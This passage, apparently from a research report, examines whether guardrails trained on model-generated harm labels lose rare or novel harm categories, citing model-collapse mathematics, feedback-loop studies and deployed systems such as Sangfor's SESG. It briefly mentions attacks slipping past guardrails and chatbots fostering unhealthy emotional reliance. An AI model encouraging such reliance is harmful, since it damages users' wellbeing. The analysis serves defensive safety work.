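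The failures were in tasks such as coding and mathematics, and overall agreement with experts depends mostly on common categories. The method also has a step that could lose rare ones. Before a list is accepted, four models label a few new records, and an error counts only if two of them support it, so a failure that only one model notices would be dropped. However, besides merging categories, the procedure can add one when the models find a failure that the list does not cover.

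None of these studies compared the rare categories in taxonomies that people and models built separately from the same data. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how a team of human researchers would have divided the same posts. People also merge small groups and leave things out, as the omission of companion grief shows. So the evidence shows several ways a model-built list can lose rare harms, but not that such lists lose more than human-built ones.

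### Starting from rules instead of data

A developer can start from laws and policies instead of ranking harms by frequency. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Labels* for DiagSafe, a safety benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent. They collected 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in places including the European Union, the United States and China. A model merged the provisions into labels and wrote a specification for each, with a definition and examples of dangerous and permitted behaviour. Safety experts then revised the draft. The final taxonomy has 84 labels in 34 groups, and some labels have no counterpart in the four benchmarks the researchers compared it with.

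DiagSafe gives animal welfare its own group within crime and violence, even though a sample of ordinary chats might contain hardly any examples. On the benchmark, three models' rates of unsafe responses were within 0.3 percentage points of one another across crime and violence as a whole, but differed by up to 8.3 points on animal welfare. Merging animal welfare into the larger category would have hidden this difference. The difference may partly be chance, because the 34 groups average only about 100 prompts each, so 8.3 points could mean eight or nine responses.

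Li and colleagues admit that DiagSafe may miss "rare, emerging, or highly localized" harms, because a model wrote the specifications and its coverage of possible risks is limited. Models also used the specifications to write every test prompt and the criteria for judging the responses. If a specification for animal welfare mentioned beatings and neglect but not poisoning, the benchmark would probably have no prompt about poisoning a neighbour's dog, and a guardrail could get a perfect score without being tested on one.

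The human checks would be unlikely to catch missing harm categories, because reviewers judged only the items the models had written. They approved 324 of 336 sampled prompts and 251 of 252 sampled sets of criteria, which is strong evidence that those items were sound. Li and colleagues plan to add new regulations as they appear and to involve people more in refining the specifications. People could help with rare harms they already know about. New regulations will help less with new kinds of abuse, since governments usually write rules only after a harm becomes visible.

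## Does repeated training on model labels make the loss grow?

Developers usually reuse existing data to train a guardrail. The data for DT-Guard, for example, came from existing safety datasets, and a language model relabelled all of it. A guardrail trained on such data may then help to write, label or select examples for the next one, so a loss in one round can carry over into later rounds. Research on model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output, suggests that such losses can grow. This research applies most directly when models write the examples. When models only label real texts, developers can label the texts again, but losses can still build up if a guardrail also determines which texts they collect.

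### How model collapse works

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint. Their 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, is the best-known account of it and distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail, meaning the many cases that are each rare. In late collapse, its output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

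They trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the rounds. The main one is finite sampling, since any finite dataset may contain no example of a rare event. The second is limited model capacity. A model that can represent only one cluster will describe two separate clusters badly, however much data it has. The third is imperfect training, because the usual methods may not find the best version of a model even when it is large enough.

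To test this on text, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. Unusual text therefore remained, but some of it now consisted of accumulated errors. When the researchers mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data each round, performance fell only slightly.

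The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This probably removed uncommon wording faster than random sampling would have, similar to how always choosing the most likely label removes uncommon labels.

### The chance that a rare category disappears

The effect of finite sampling is easy to calculate. Suppose a category makes up a share p of the data and a developer draws a new dataset of n records at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − p of belonging to some other category, so the chance that the new dataset has no record of this one is

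(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The expected number of records in the category is np. If 2 records in 20,000 concern animal cruelty, then p is 0.0001, np is 2, and the chance of drawing none is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If the next model learns only the exact shares in its data, it gives a category with no records a probability of zero, so the category can never return.

For later rounds, we have to allow for the number of records going up or down each time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give an exact formula for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare categories in large datasets well. If a category starts with c records, the chance that it has disappeared after k rounds is

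e^(−c × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k + 1) = 1 − e^(−g(k))

The first five values of g are 1, 0.63, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.31. If there are two records at the start, the chance that none is left after five rounds is therefore e^(−2 × 0.312), or about 54 percent.

This happens without any bias against the category. The expected number of records stays at two throughout, because the runs where the category grows offset those where it disappears. In runs where it survives all five rounds, it averages 4.3 records. The average count across many runs therefore doesn't show the loss.

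Bias speeds up the loss. If each round also recovers only 80 percent of the cases, the expected number falls from 2 to 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66, after five rounds. The table shows the chance that no records are left, with this bias included in the last column.

| Records at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 5 rounds, with 20% of cases missed each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
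| 2 | 14% | 54% | 83% | 75% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 40% | 24% |
| 50 | almost 0% | under 0.01% | 1% | 0.07% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the time taken to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data, so fairly common words should last for very many rounds. The same would be true of common harms. But a category with 50 records may include only two about poisoning a neighbour's dog, and the first row of the table applies to those two even if the category as a whole is unlikely to be lost.

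After enough rounds of training, every category but one would disappear. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple language model trained only on its predecessor's output, even though each model's estimates are unbiased. The chance that a particular outcome is the last one left equals its original share, which would be 1 in 10,000 for the animal cruelty records.

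These formulas leave out what a language model learned from other data. A model whose pretraining data covered cruelty to animals could generate an example even if its latest dataset contained none, so a lost category can return in practice. The formulas also leave out limited capacity and imperfect training, which could make the loss of categories worse.

### The case against model collapse

Some researchers think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. For example, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One called this collapse because the error had increased, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the increase had stopped.

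The OPT-125m experiment has the same ambiguity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the models' error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. They argue that this does not meet several definitions of collapse, including the loss of rare data.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the experiments are unrealistic. The most alarming results come from studies that discard all the data after each round and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. In practice, generated text accumulates alongside real text, and developers keep improving their filters. Even if developers did replace all their data each round, total collapse would be extremely slow, because the expected number of rounds grows with the size and variety of the dataset. For a dataset as large as the public web, they estimate that people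 could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing earlier training data and adding to it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When the next model trained only on the new stories, error on test stories rose from round to round. When it trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. They found the same contrast in a model that generates the shapes of molecules.

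They also proved the result for linear regression, a simple model that fits a straight line to data. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds about the same amount of error (one unit), so five rounds add five units. If the data accumulate, the new answers make up a shrinking share of the dataset, and round i adds only about 1/i² units. Five rounds then add 1.46 units, and the total error added never exceeds about 1.65 units. More data alone does not cap the error. If the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output, five rounds add 2.28 units and the error keeps growing slowly. Ott (2025) similarly concludes in *Context Collapse* that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain old data.

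Generated text can speed up training. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on real web text, generated text or a mixture. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds real ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained only on real pages. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training only on real ones, but it did not degrade performance. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse, and the researchers saw patterns in the textbook mixtures that model-collapse theory predicts. They ran only one round, so they did not test what happens when generated text feeds into the next generator.

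### Why a stable average does not protect a rare category

These results are good evidence against the prediction that generated data will make future models useless. But most of them concern average error, which barely changes when a rare category disappears.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they trained a series of models to generate pictures of faces. The faces became less varied even when the researchers kept all the data. The models still reproduced major differences, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate smaller details, such as glasses and accessories. This is only suggestive for text, because these were a different kind of model and their error rose slowly, while the language models' error did not.

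Kang and colleagues also found that web text covered more of the vocabulary in their test data than any generated dataset did, but the models trained on it didn't perform best on average. A developer who chose data by average performance could therefore end up with narrower coverage without noticing.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept this point. They distinguish a model's average error from its error on rare cases, and they forecast that models will lose some real data from the tail, though they think it is unclear how much or how quickly. They also note that the harm often falls disproportionately on particular subgroups. The critics and the theory's supporters therefore disagree much less about rare categories than about whether models will fail altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the loss of rare data to whether data accumulate, and the proof about average error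 does not establish whether accumulation prevents that loss.

Keeping the original data preserves the two animal cruelty records, but their share of the dataset can still fall. If the developer adds 20,000 generated records in each of five rounds and none concerns cruelty to animals, the dataset has two such records in 120,000, and their share drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 60,000. A guardrail trained on this data would have less chance of learning the category, and a developer who later drew a smaller sample to save money could easily lose both records.

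Guardrail developers may also have more reason to replace old data, instead of adding to it, than developers who pretrain models on web data. A new harm taxonomy can make old labels unusable, and developers may discard much of a dataset to balance it, as DT-Guard's developers did.

### When models write the examples

The extinction calculation applies most directly to pipelines where a model writes the examples, because a kind of harm that the model never writes about is absent from the data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that common settings for generating text can remove the tail of rare outputs even without bad luck in sampling. One setting excludes unlikely words at each step. Another, temperature, controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, a word that was 1/100 as likely as another becomes 1/10,000 as likely,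 because the setting squares the ratio between them.

Generating more text helps, but with diminishing returns. In one distribution that Dohmatob and colleagues use, the share of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^1.5, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many samples to find twice as many distinct items.

Developers can avoid much of this loss by prompting a model for examples of each harm by name. If they ask for 500 examples of cruelty to animals, they may get 500, however rare such messages are in real traffic. This works only if someone has listed the harm and the model does not refuse to write the examples. Even then, the examples may all be similar, with 500 about beatings and none about poison.

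*It's All Training* (2026) describes one way to control this. The researchers generated all the text in their training set, but they based it mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles and generated the same number of questions from each selected passage. Giving one large model a series of different instructions produced questions that were too similar, so they trained a separate model to write questions and varied features such as question type, difficulty and the kind of user asking.

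The approach produced a model with about 600 million parameters that came within 4.7 percentage points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, with far less training data. It did substantially worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of source articles. They had already added thousands of articles on law, medicine and chemistry after earlier tests revealed gaps. A guardrail developer could likewise start from real examples of each harm, but would have to notice which harms had no examples.

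Repeated generation can also affect groups unequally. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new biographies, and retrained it on those for five rounds. They then tested how well it could identify professions from real biographies and scored the gap in recall between men and women in the same profession.

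| Model | Accuracy | Gap score (lower is better) | Score on general exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on real biographies | 80.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| After 4 rounds, continuing real openings | 81.9% | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| After 5 rounds, continuing real openings | 77.4% | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| After 5 rounds, writing from three examples | 71.7% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

After four rounds of continuing the openings of real biographies, the model was slightly more accurate than at the start, but the gap had widened by about half. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model had improved. In the other method, the model saw three real examples before writing. The gap then widened to 18.8 in the second round but had almost returned to its starting level by the fifth.

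Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness increases before the usual signs of collapse appear. This is less clear because exam scores also fell, so anyone who ran that test would have noticed a problem. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text improved, but the researchers calculated it on each round's training data, and generated text is often easier to predict. Men and women are both large groups, so the study is evidence that averages can hide growing differences rather than evidence about rare categories.

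### When models only label real texts

If a model only labels real texts, a message about poisoning a dog stays in the dataset whatever label it gets. Its harm category can still disappear from the labels, and a guardrail trained on those labels will not learn it. But the developer can recover the category by having people or a better model label the same texts again.

An arithmetic experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues illustrates both points. They trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is rarely large for random pairs. The model's answers for new random pairs left out many of the rarer divisors, and a second model trained on those answers failed to learn some of what a model trained on correct answers had learned. However, the number pairs were intact, so anyone could have calculated the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones.

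Whether labelling errors grow over several rounds depends on how developers train each labelling model. If they use the same model every time, it will repeat its mistakes but not add to them. If each model learns only from its predecessor's labels and finds 80 percent of the cases its predecessor found, 33 percent of the first model's cases will still have the right label after five rounds. Developers could stop this decline at any point by switching to a new model trained on other data.

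The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues for linear regression is directly relevant here, because its inputs come from the real distribution in every round and only the answers come from earlier models. It suggests that keeping old labels, including the original human ones, would limit the growth of random labelling errors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to groups of models that learn from one another's answers, and proves that some of them collapse. It adds that a model trained on much less data can degrade others that learn from it.

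But these proofs assume that errors come from random noise. If every labelling model labels coded abuse as harmless, keeping more of their labels will only repeat the mistake.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports the closest experiments to repeated harm labelling. It studies datasets that grow each round by m new items with human labels and k new items labelled by the latest model. An illustrative example is a set of photos of women in healthcare who could be nurses or doctors, with nothing in the photos to show which. If two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse", a model that always chooses the most likely label increases that share every round, while one that draws labels at random in the learned proportions keeps it at two-thirds.

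They also proved a limit on how far this can go. Let δ be the most by which training can shift some average property of the labels away from its value in the training data. Then the total shift can never exceed

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human label. Human labels therefore keep the process stable even if it continues indefinitely.

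This guarantee may give little protection to a rare harm. If δ is 0.005 percentage points for the share of texts labelled with a harm, and one label in ten is human, that share could shift by up to 0.05 points. A harm in 10 percent of the texts would hardly be affected, but one in 0.01 percent could disappear without exceeding the limit.

Taori and Hashimoto found that repeated training on a skewed set of photos made a classifier more accurate but also more biased, though the bias stayed within the predicted limits. In a second test, where models described what people in photos were doing, gender bias grew significantly. In a third, language models that completed toxic prompts became more toxic over the rounds, but much less so when they sampled words at random than when they used beam search.

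### When a guardrail selects its own training data

Taori and Hashimoto assumed that the mix of incoming photos stays the same whatever the model does. That assumption is often false in moderation, where a guardrail's flags can determine which messages developers save, label and use to train the next version. The real messages that would correct the guardrail then never enter the dataset, so relabelling it cannot recover them.

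Suppose users send 1,000 abusive messages in coded language each month, and the first guardrail flags 300 of them. The developer sends only the flagged messages to the labelling model, which marks 80 percent of them, or 240, as harmful. The next guardrail learns from those 240 messages and catches 80 percent of messages of the same kinds, but none of the others.

| Guardrail | Coded messages flagged, out of 1,000 | Labelled harmful and used for training | Recall on messages like its training data |
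|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 240 | – |
| Second | 192 | 154 | 80% |
| Third | 123 | 98 | 80% |
| Fourth | 79 | 63 | 80% |
| Fifth | 50 | 40 | 80% |

True recall falls from 30 to 5 percent, but measured recall stays at 80 percent if the developer tests each guardrail on messages set aside from its own training data. The example is pessimistic because real classifiers usually catch some messages unlike those they have seen, and because it assumes that the developer discards the older data. User reports, or a random sample of messages that the guardrail did not flag, would also supply cases that it missed.

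*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that selection can cause this kind of narrowing. Developers often filter generated data by keeping the examples that most resemble a set of real ones. The researchers prove for a simple statistical model that if the filter always favours examples near one fixed point, variety eventually falls to zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. Keeping all the earlier data is no longer enough to prevent collapse when data is filtered this way.

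In one experiment with image generators, the generator made images of ten kinds of object, and a filter kept those closest to the average of a reference set that contained only aeroplanes. The share of the other nine kinds fell rapidly over the rounds. This reference set is extreme, but a guardrail trained mostly on insults and threats might select new data in a similar way.

In a less extreme test, the researchers divided the real images unevenly among ten parties, so each had an incomplete reference. After ten rounds on the same ten kinds of object, two of the three standard filters produced worse images than random selection, and all three produced less varied ones. On pictures of faces, which resemble one another more, the filters did better than random selection. Two new methods that combined information from all ten parties gave the best image quality on every dataset. The problem was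 therefore the narrow reference, and a filter with a broad reference could help preserve variety.

The experiments differ from harm labelling in two important ways. The filters chose among generated images rather than real messages, and the researchers did not add the original real images to the growing training pool. A guardrail developer who kept a broad set of real messages would probably lose variety more slowly.

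No published experiment appears to have followed individual harm categories through several rounds of model labelling. Taori and Hashimoto come closest, with real inputs and repeated labels, but they measured gender bias, skewed classes and toxicity rather than the loss of rare harms. Each way of losing a rare harm described here has support from mathematics or from experiments on other tasks, but nobody has measured how quickly the losses would build up in a guardrail's training data.

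## What happens when a kind of abuse appears that no labelling model has seen?

A novel harm starts with no category and no labelled examples, so a guardrail can catch it only by generalising from the harms it was trained on. This works fairly well when the new harm resembles familiar ones, but poorly when its texts look ordinary. Developers can retrain the guardrail in about a day, but only after somebody has noticed the new cases and described what is wrong with them.

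### Harms removed from the training data

The most hopeful evidence comes from LEG, a small guardrail that marks prompts as safe or unsafe. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed every training example of four randomly chosen harm topics from the WildGuard data, then compared the resulting guardrail with one trained on all the data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

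| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Performance hardly changed on three of the four topics. This version of LEG has only 86 million parameters, yet it had apparently learned something general about unsafe requests that carried over to topics it had no labelled examples of.

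Recall on copyright may have fallen further than F1 did. Islam and Surdeanu describe the topics as labels on unsafe prompts. If that means the test for each topic contained no safe prompts, precision was 100 percent and F1 depended only on recall. An F1 of 87.3 would then mean a recall of about 77 percent, and 62.2 would mean about 45 percent. Copyright probably suffered most because a request for the full text of a novel is polite and involves no danger, so a guardrail learns little about it from examples of other harms.

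Two things made the test easier than detecting a real novel harm would be. The training data still included a closely related topic, material harm caused by spreading misinformation, which may explain why the score for disinformation did not change. More importantly, LEG starts from DeBERTa, a language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which must have included plenty about violence and fraud. Removing the labels for these harms could not remove the information DeBERTa had already absorbed about them.

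The result is therefore more reassuring about rare harms than about novel ones. A guardrail with no examples of animal cruelty might well catch a message about poisoning a neighbour's dog, because it resembles messages about poisoning people. But a scam invented after the model's pretraining might not resemble anything the model has learned.

Guardrails can also fail on unfamiliar wording. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guardrails tested did worse on 145 privately written prompts than on public ones, with one falling from 91 to 34 percent accuracy. This finding concerns new phrasing rather than new harms.

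Training on known harms might make a model worse at recognising others. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that image guardrails trained under one safety policy often did badly under a different one. QwenGuard-7B scored 3.7 out of 100 on spam images and 12.2 on political ones, while a general-purpose Qwen model of similar size scored about 23 on both. QwenGuard did better than the general model on sexual and shocking images, so training may have made it better at recognising the harms in its policy and worse at recognising the rest.

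Piao and colleagues first taught a model to describe unsafe images in detail, without judging them. This alone gave an overall score of 67, compared with 44 for QwenGuard. Rewarding the model for correct decisions under a written policy then raised the score to 72. Broad knowledge of what harmful material looks like seems to transfer better than practice at applying one list of categories.

### Three harms that a working guardrail missed

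Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe harms that turned up in real traffic. The Chinese security company Sangfor deployed the first version of its guardrail on 30 March 2026. It also ran SESG ("self-evolving safety guardrails"), a system that looks for the guardrail's failures and retrains it to fix them. The study covers several new ways of disguising familiar requests and three kinds of harm that were missing from the training data.

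One of these is false claims about which country a place belongs to, such as a question about hot pot that treats the Chinese city of Chongqing as part of South Korea. Another is confident but dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. The third is help with gambling, including a question about which betting system is more scientific for a dice game. All of these texts read like everyday questions or statements.

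The table shows F1 scores on test sets that Ming and colleagues made mostly from real traffic. The last row, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, shows what a guardrail would score if it flagged every text.

| Guardrail | Territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.1 | 63.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.9 | 66.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 21.2 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
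| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6 | 88.8 | 84.2 |
| Sangfor's first version | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| Sangfor's version after training on the category | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Flagging everything | 69.4 | 82.1 | 64.2 |

Eight existing guardrails, including four smaller ones, had scores ranging from 0 to 27 for territorial claims. On all three harms, most of them did worse than a guardrail that flagged everything.

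On gambling, Sangfor's first version caught about 152 of the 357 harmful texts (43 percent) and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the harmless ones. After training on the category, the model caught 99 percent of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the harmless ones.

Training on one of these harms did not help the guardrail detect another. When Sangfor trained its guardrail on false territorial claims, the score for that category rose from 25 to 99, but the score for dangerous safety advice went from 71 to 70. Both categories involve false information, but recognising them requires different knowledge, such as where borders lie or what to do about a gas leak. LEG's two misinformation topics were probably much more alike.

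### How far to trust these scores

The very low scores for territorial claims partly reflect different policies. A mistaken question about hot pot, for example, does not obviously belong in any of ShieldGemma's four categories. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps on field-specific rules. ShieldGemma-9B had an F1 of 2 on finance and 51 on cybersecurity, while a guardrail from IBM scored 90 and 85. A score near zero can therefore mean that the developers never intended the guardrail to block that kind of content.

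Gambling has a similar problem, since it is legal in many places. Dangerous safety advice is a fairer comparison, because few developers would want a chatbot to give advice that could cause an explosion. But this was the smallest test, with 128 harmful texts and 56 harmless ones, and many guardrails may not be designed to check whether safety advice is correct.

The tests also mix Chinese and English, and Ming and colleagues attribute part of the gap to ShieldGemma and Llama Guard's focus on English. The team ran all the tests itself. No public tests existed for these three harms, so Sangfor's staff defined each harm, and the retrained guardrail learned those definitions, which the other guardrails did not have.

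Sangfor also drew its test cases from traffic that its own guardrail had mishandled, which makes the early versions look worse than they would on ordinary examples. The selection was evidently not strict, since the first version still caught 43 percent of the gambling texts. This casts little doubt on the improvement from retraining, which was large in every category, but it does mean that the scores of 99 may not hold for gambling texts from another company's users.

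### A detector for unfamiliar meanings

A person or a system has to detect a harm before a guardrail can be retrained to catch it. Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that updates its guardrail when a detector finds unusual inputs. The detector never fired on the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice because the texts did not look unusual. AdaptiveGuard therefore never adapted to them, and its F1 scores stayed at 19 and 70.

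The detector did flag some gambling texts. The researchers then gave AdaptiveGuard the full set of training examples that SESG had produced, and it reached an F1 of 86. Its main weakness on the other two harms was therefore that it failed to notice them. The comparison cannot show how well it would have learned those harms if the detector had flagged them.

SESG looks for unfamiliar meanings instead. It converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the ten most similar items in the guardrail's training data. The novelty score is the average distance to those ten:

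novelty score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) ÷ 10

Each distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and the similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the ten nearest items all have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.1, and if they all have a similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.4.

The system sets the threshold by scoring each training item in the same way against the rest of the training data, and keeps only conversations that score above the 99th percentile of those results. Once a new version of the guardrail has learned a category, its examples join the training data, so later cases in that category no longer look novel.

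Most of the conversations that pass this threshold will be harmless. If a service handled 100,000 conversations a day, similar in variety to the training data, about 1,000 would pass by design. SESG therefore sorts them into groups and sends a group to human reviewers only when it has at least 30 members. The reviewers decide whether the group shows a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. The 30-member minimum saves reviewers' time, whereas minimum group sizes in taxonomy tools such as Clio mainly protect privacy, but both make rare harms easier to miss.

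The novelty score can also miss harms that a labelling model has marked as harmless, because it measures distance to the training texts and ignores their labels. Suppose a labelling model had marked ten gambling requests as harmless and they stayed in the training data. New gambling requests would then have ten close neighbours and a low novelty score. A mislabelled harm could therefore be harder to discover with this score than one that is missing from the training data.

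Harms that resemble everyday conversation may also go undetected. A false claim hidden in a question about hot pot could be close in meaning to many ordinary questions about food. Ming and colleagues argue that such texts lie far from the training data in meaning, but they do not report what share of harmful cases the score finds, or whether any of the three categories was first found with it. They write that these gaps are found mainly by customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting past the guardrail. The study gives much stronger evidence that a guardrail can be retrained quickly than that new kinds of harm can be found automatically.

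### Retraining in less than a day

When reviewers confirm a new harm, they write a description of what it does and doesn't include and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. The description for gambling, for example, covers advice on how to bet or cheat and anything that encourages gambling, but not research on gambling or warnings against it.

Three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows, stay close to the subject because the guardrail might otherwise learn to flag every mention of money or betting.

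Another model checks the labels against the reviewers' description. The system then runs the current guardrail on the examples and keeps all those it gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. For gambling, this left 2,740 of the 4,000 examples. Finally, the system trains a new guardrail from the base model on these examples and the data from earlier rounds, so that it does not forget older harms.

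The new version can go into service if its F1 on the new harm is at least 95 and its score on each previously added harm has fallen by no more than 5 points. A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs an extra stage of training to correct its mistakes. None of the three new harms needed the extra stage. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

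Using models to produce harm labels works well here because people decide what the harm is, and models apply that decision thousands of times, faster than any team of annotators could. As in DiagSafe, though, the models would probably leave out whatever the description of the harm does not mention.

The three harms were also new only to the guardrail. GPT-5 and the other models could already generate text about gambling and gas leaks, so 30 examples were enough to guide what they wrote. Violations of territorial sovereignty already appeared in Sangfor's list of ten broad harm types. Nobody has shown that the process would work as well for a harm missing from the training data of the models writing the examples.

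One of Sangfor's failures suggests that SESG might not cope with a new kind of abuse. After two attempts, SESG still could not fix a weakness to attacks in a less widely used language, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages. Sangfor's staff had to take over.

### How long thirty cases can take

The 16 to 24 hours begin when reviewers start confirming the harm, but harmful messages may have been getting through for much longer. Suppose a new kind of abuse occurs once a day and the novelty score catches half of the cases. The group then gains one case every two days, so it takes 60 days to reach 30. Cutting the retraining time from 16 hours to 8 would shorten the total delay by less than 1 percent.

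The table repeats the calculation for other invented rates. The waiting time is 30 divided by the number of cases caught per day.

| How often the abuse occurs | Wait if the score catches half | Wait if the score catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times a day | 14 hours | 3 days |
| 10 times a day | 6 days | 30 days |
| Once a day | 60 days | 300 days |
| Once a week | 420 days | Nearly 6 years |

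A new scam that spreads quickly would reach reviewers within hours or days. The long delays affect harms that stay uncommon, which may still be severe. Large services also have an advantage in finding new harms. If a harm appears in one conversation in 10,000, a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 cases daily, while one with 10,000 would have one.

The calculation assumes that all the cases land in one group. If the software split the cases evenly between two groups, neither would reach 30 until day 120. It also assumes that the company keeps old conversations. If the company deleted conversations after 30 days, the group would stay at about 15 members and might never reach the reviewers.

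Lowering the minimum to 10 would cut the 60 days to 20, but people would have more groups to read, most of them harmless. A developer could instead lower the minimum only for potentially severe groups, although a model would then have to judge the severity of a harm nobody has defined.

A customer complaint or a random audit of traffic marked safe can reveal a harm after a single case. Reviewers at Sangfor would still need 30 examples before the models could write training data. They might find these quickly by searching old conversations for similar ones, if enough cases had already happened. For a harm that occurs once a week, even a perfect search would need about seven months of traffic.

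### Emotional reliance on chatbots

OpenAI added unhealthy emotional reliance on chatbots to its baseline safety tests in October 2025, only after cases had appeared. The harm is that a person might become so attached to a chatbot that they neglect their relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company had long tested its models for responses about suicide and self-harm.

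The test did not exist when the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model launched. OpenAI later ran it on that version, and only 50.7 percent of the responses were acceptable, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The October version scored 97.6 percent. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were handling badly, so the August version failed far less often in ordinary use than on the test. But that version still had a large weakness that the standard tests could not measure at launch.

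The improvement looks smaller in another comparison. Clinicians reviewed responses to 507 difficult conversations and found that the new model gave 42 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older model. The two results do not conflict, because the comparisons used different conversations and different earlier models. But a reader who saw only the automated score might think the problem was almost solved.

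The idea existed before October. The WildGuard data from 2024 already had a category for over-reliance in mental-health crises. OpenAI had also done earlier work on emotional reliance, and its *Helping people when they need it most* describes GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy levels of it. But a developer whose taxonomy came only from OpenAI's baseline tests would have had no category for this harm until OpenAI added it to those tests.

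This harm is also hard to find by reading individual messages. If someone tells a chatbot that they enjoy its company, a labelling model would reasonably mark the message as harmless. The problem may become clear only after weeks of conversations, or from what the person has stopped doing elsewhere. A novelty score would probably miss it too, because friendly messages closely resemble one another.

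OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week and 0.03 percent of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about three such messages. False alarms can easily outnumber cases this rare, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall.

People did much of the work of defining the problem. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its research on sensitive conversations, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating the models' answers. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Once OpenAI had written policies, language models could grade responses against them in bulk. As at Sangfor, the models' part began after people had described the harm.

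### Guardrails that read the rules

Some newer guardrails can enforce a new rule without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a text to check, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs a decision along with its reasoning. An ordinary classifier learns what to flag from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

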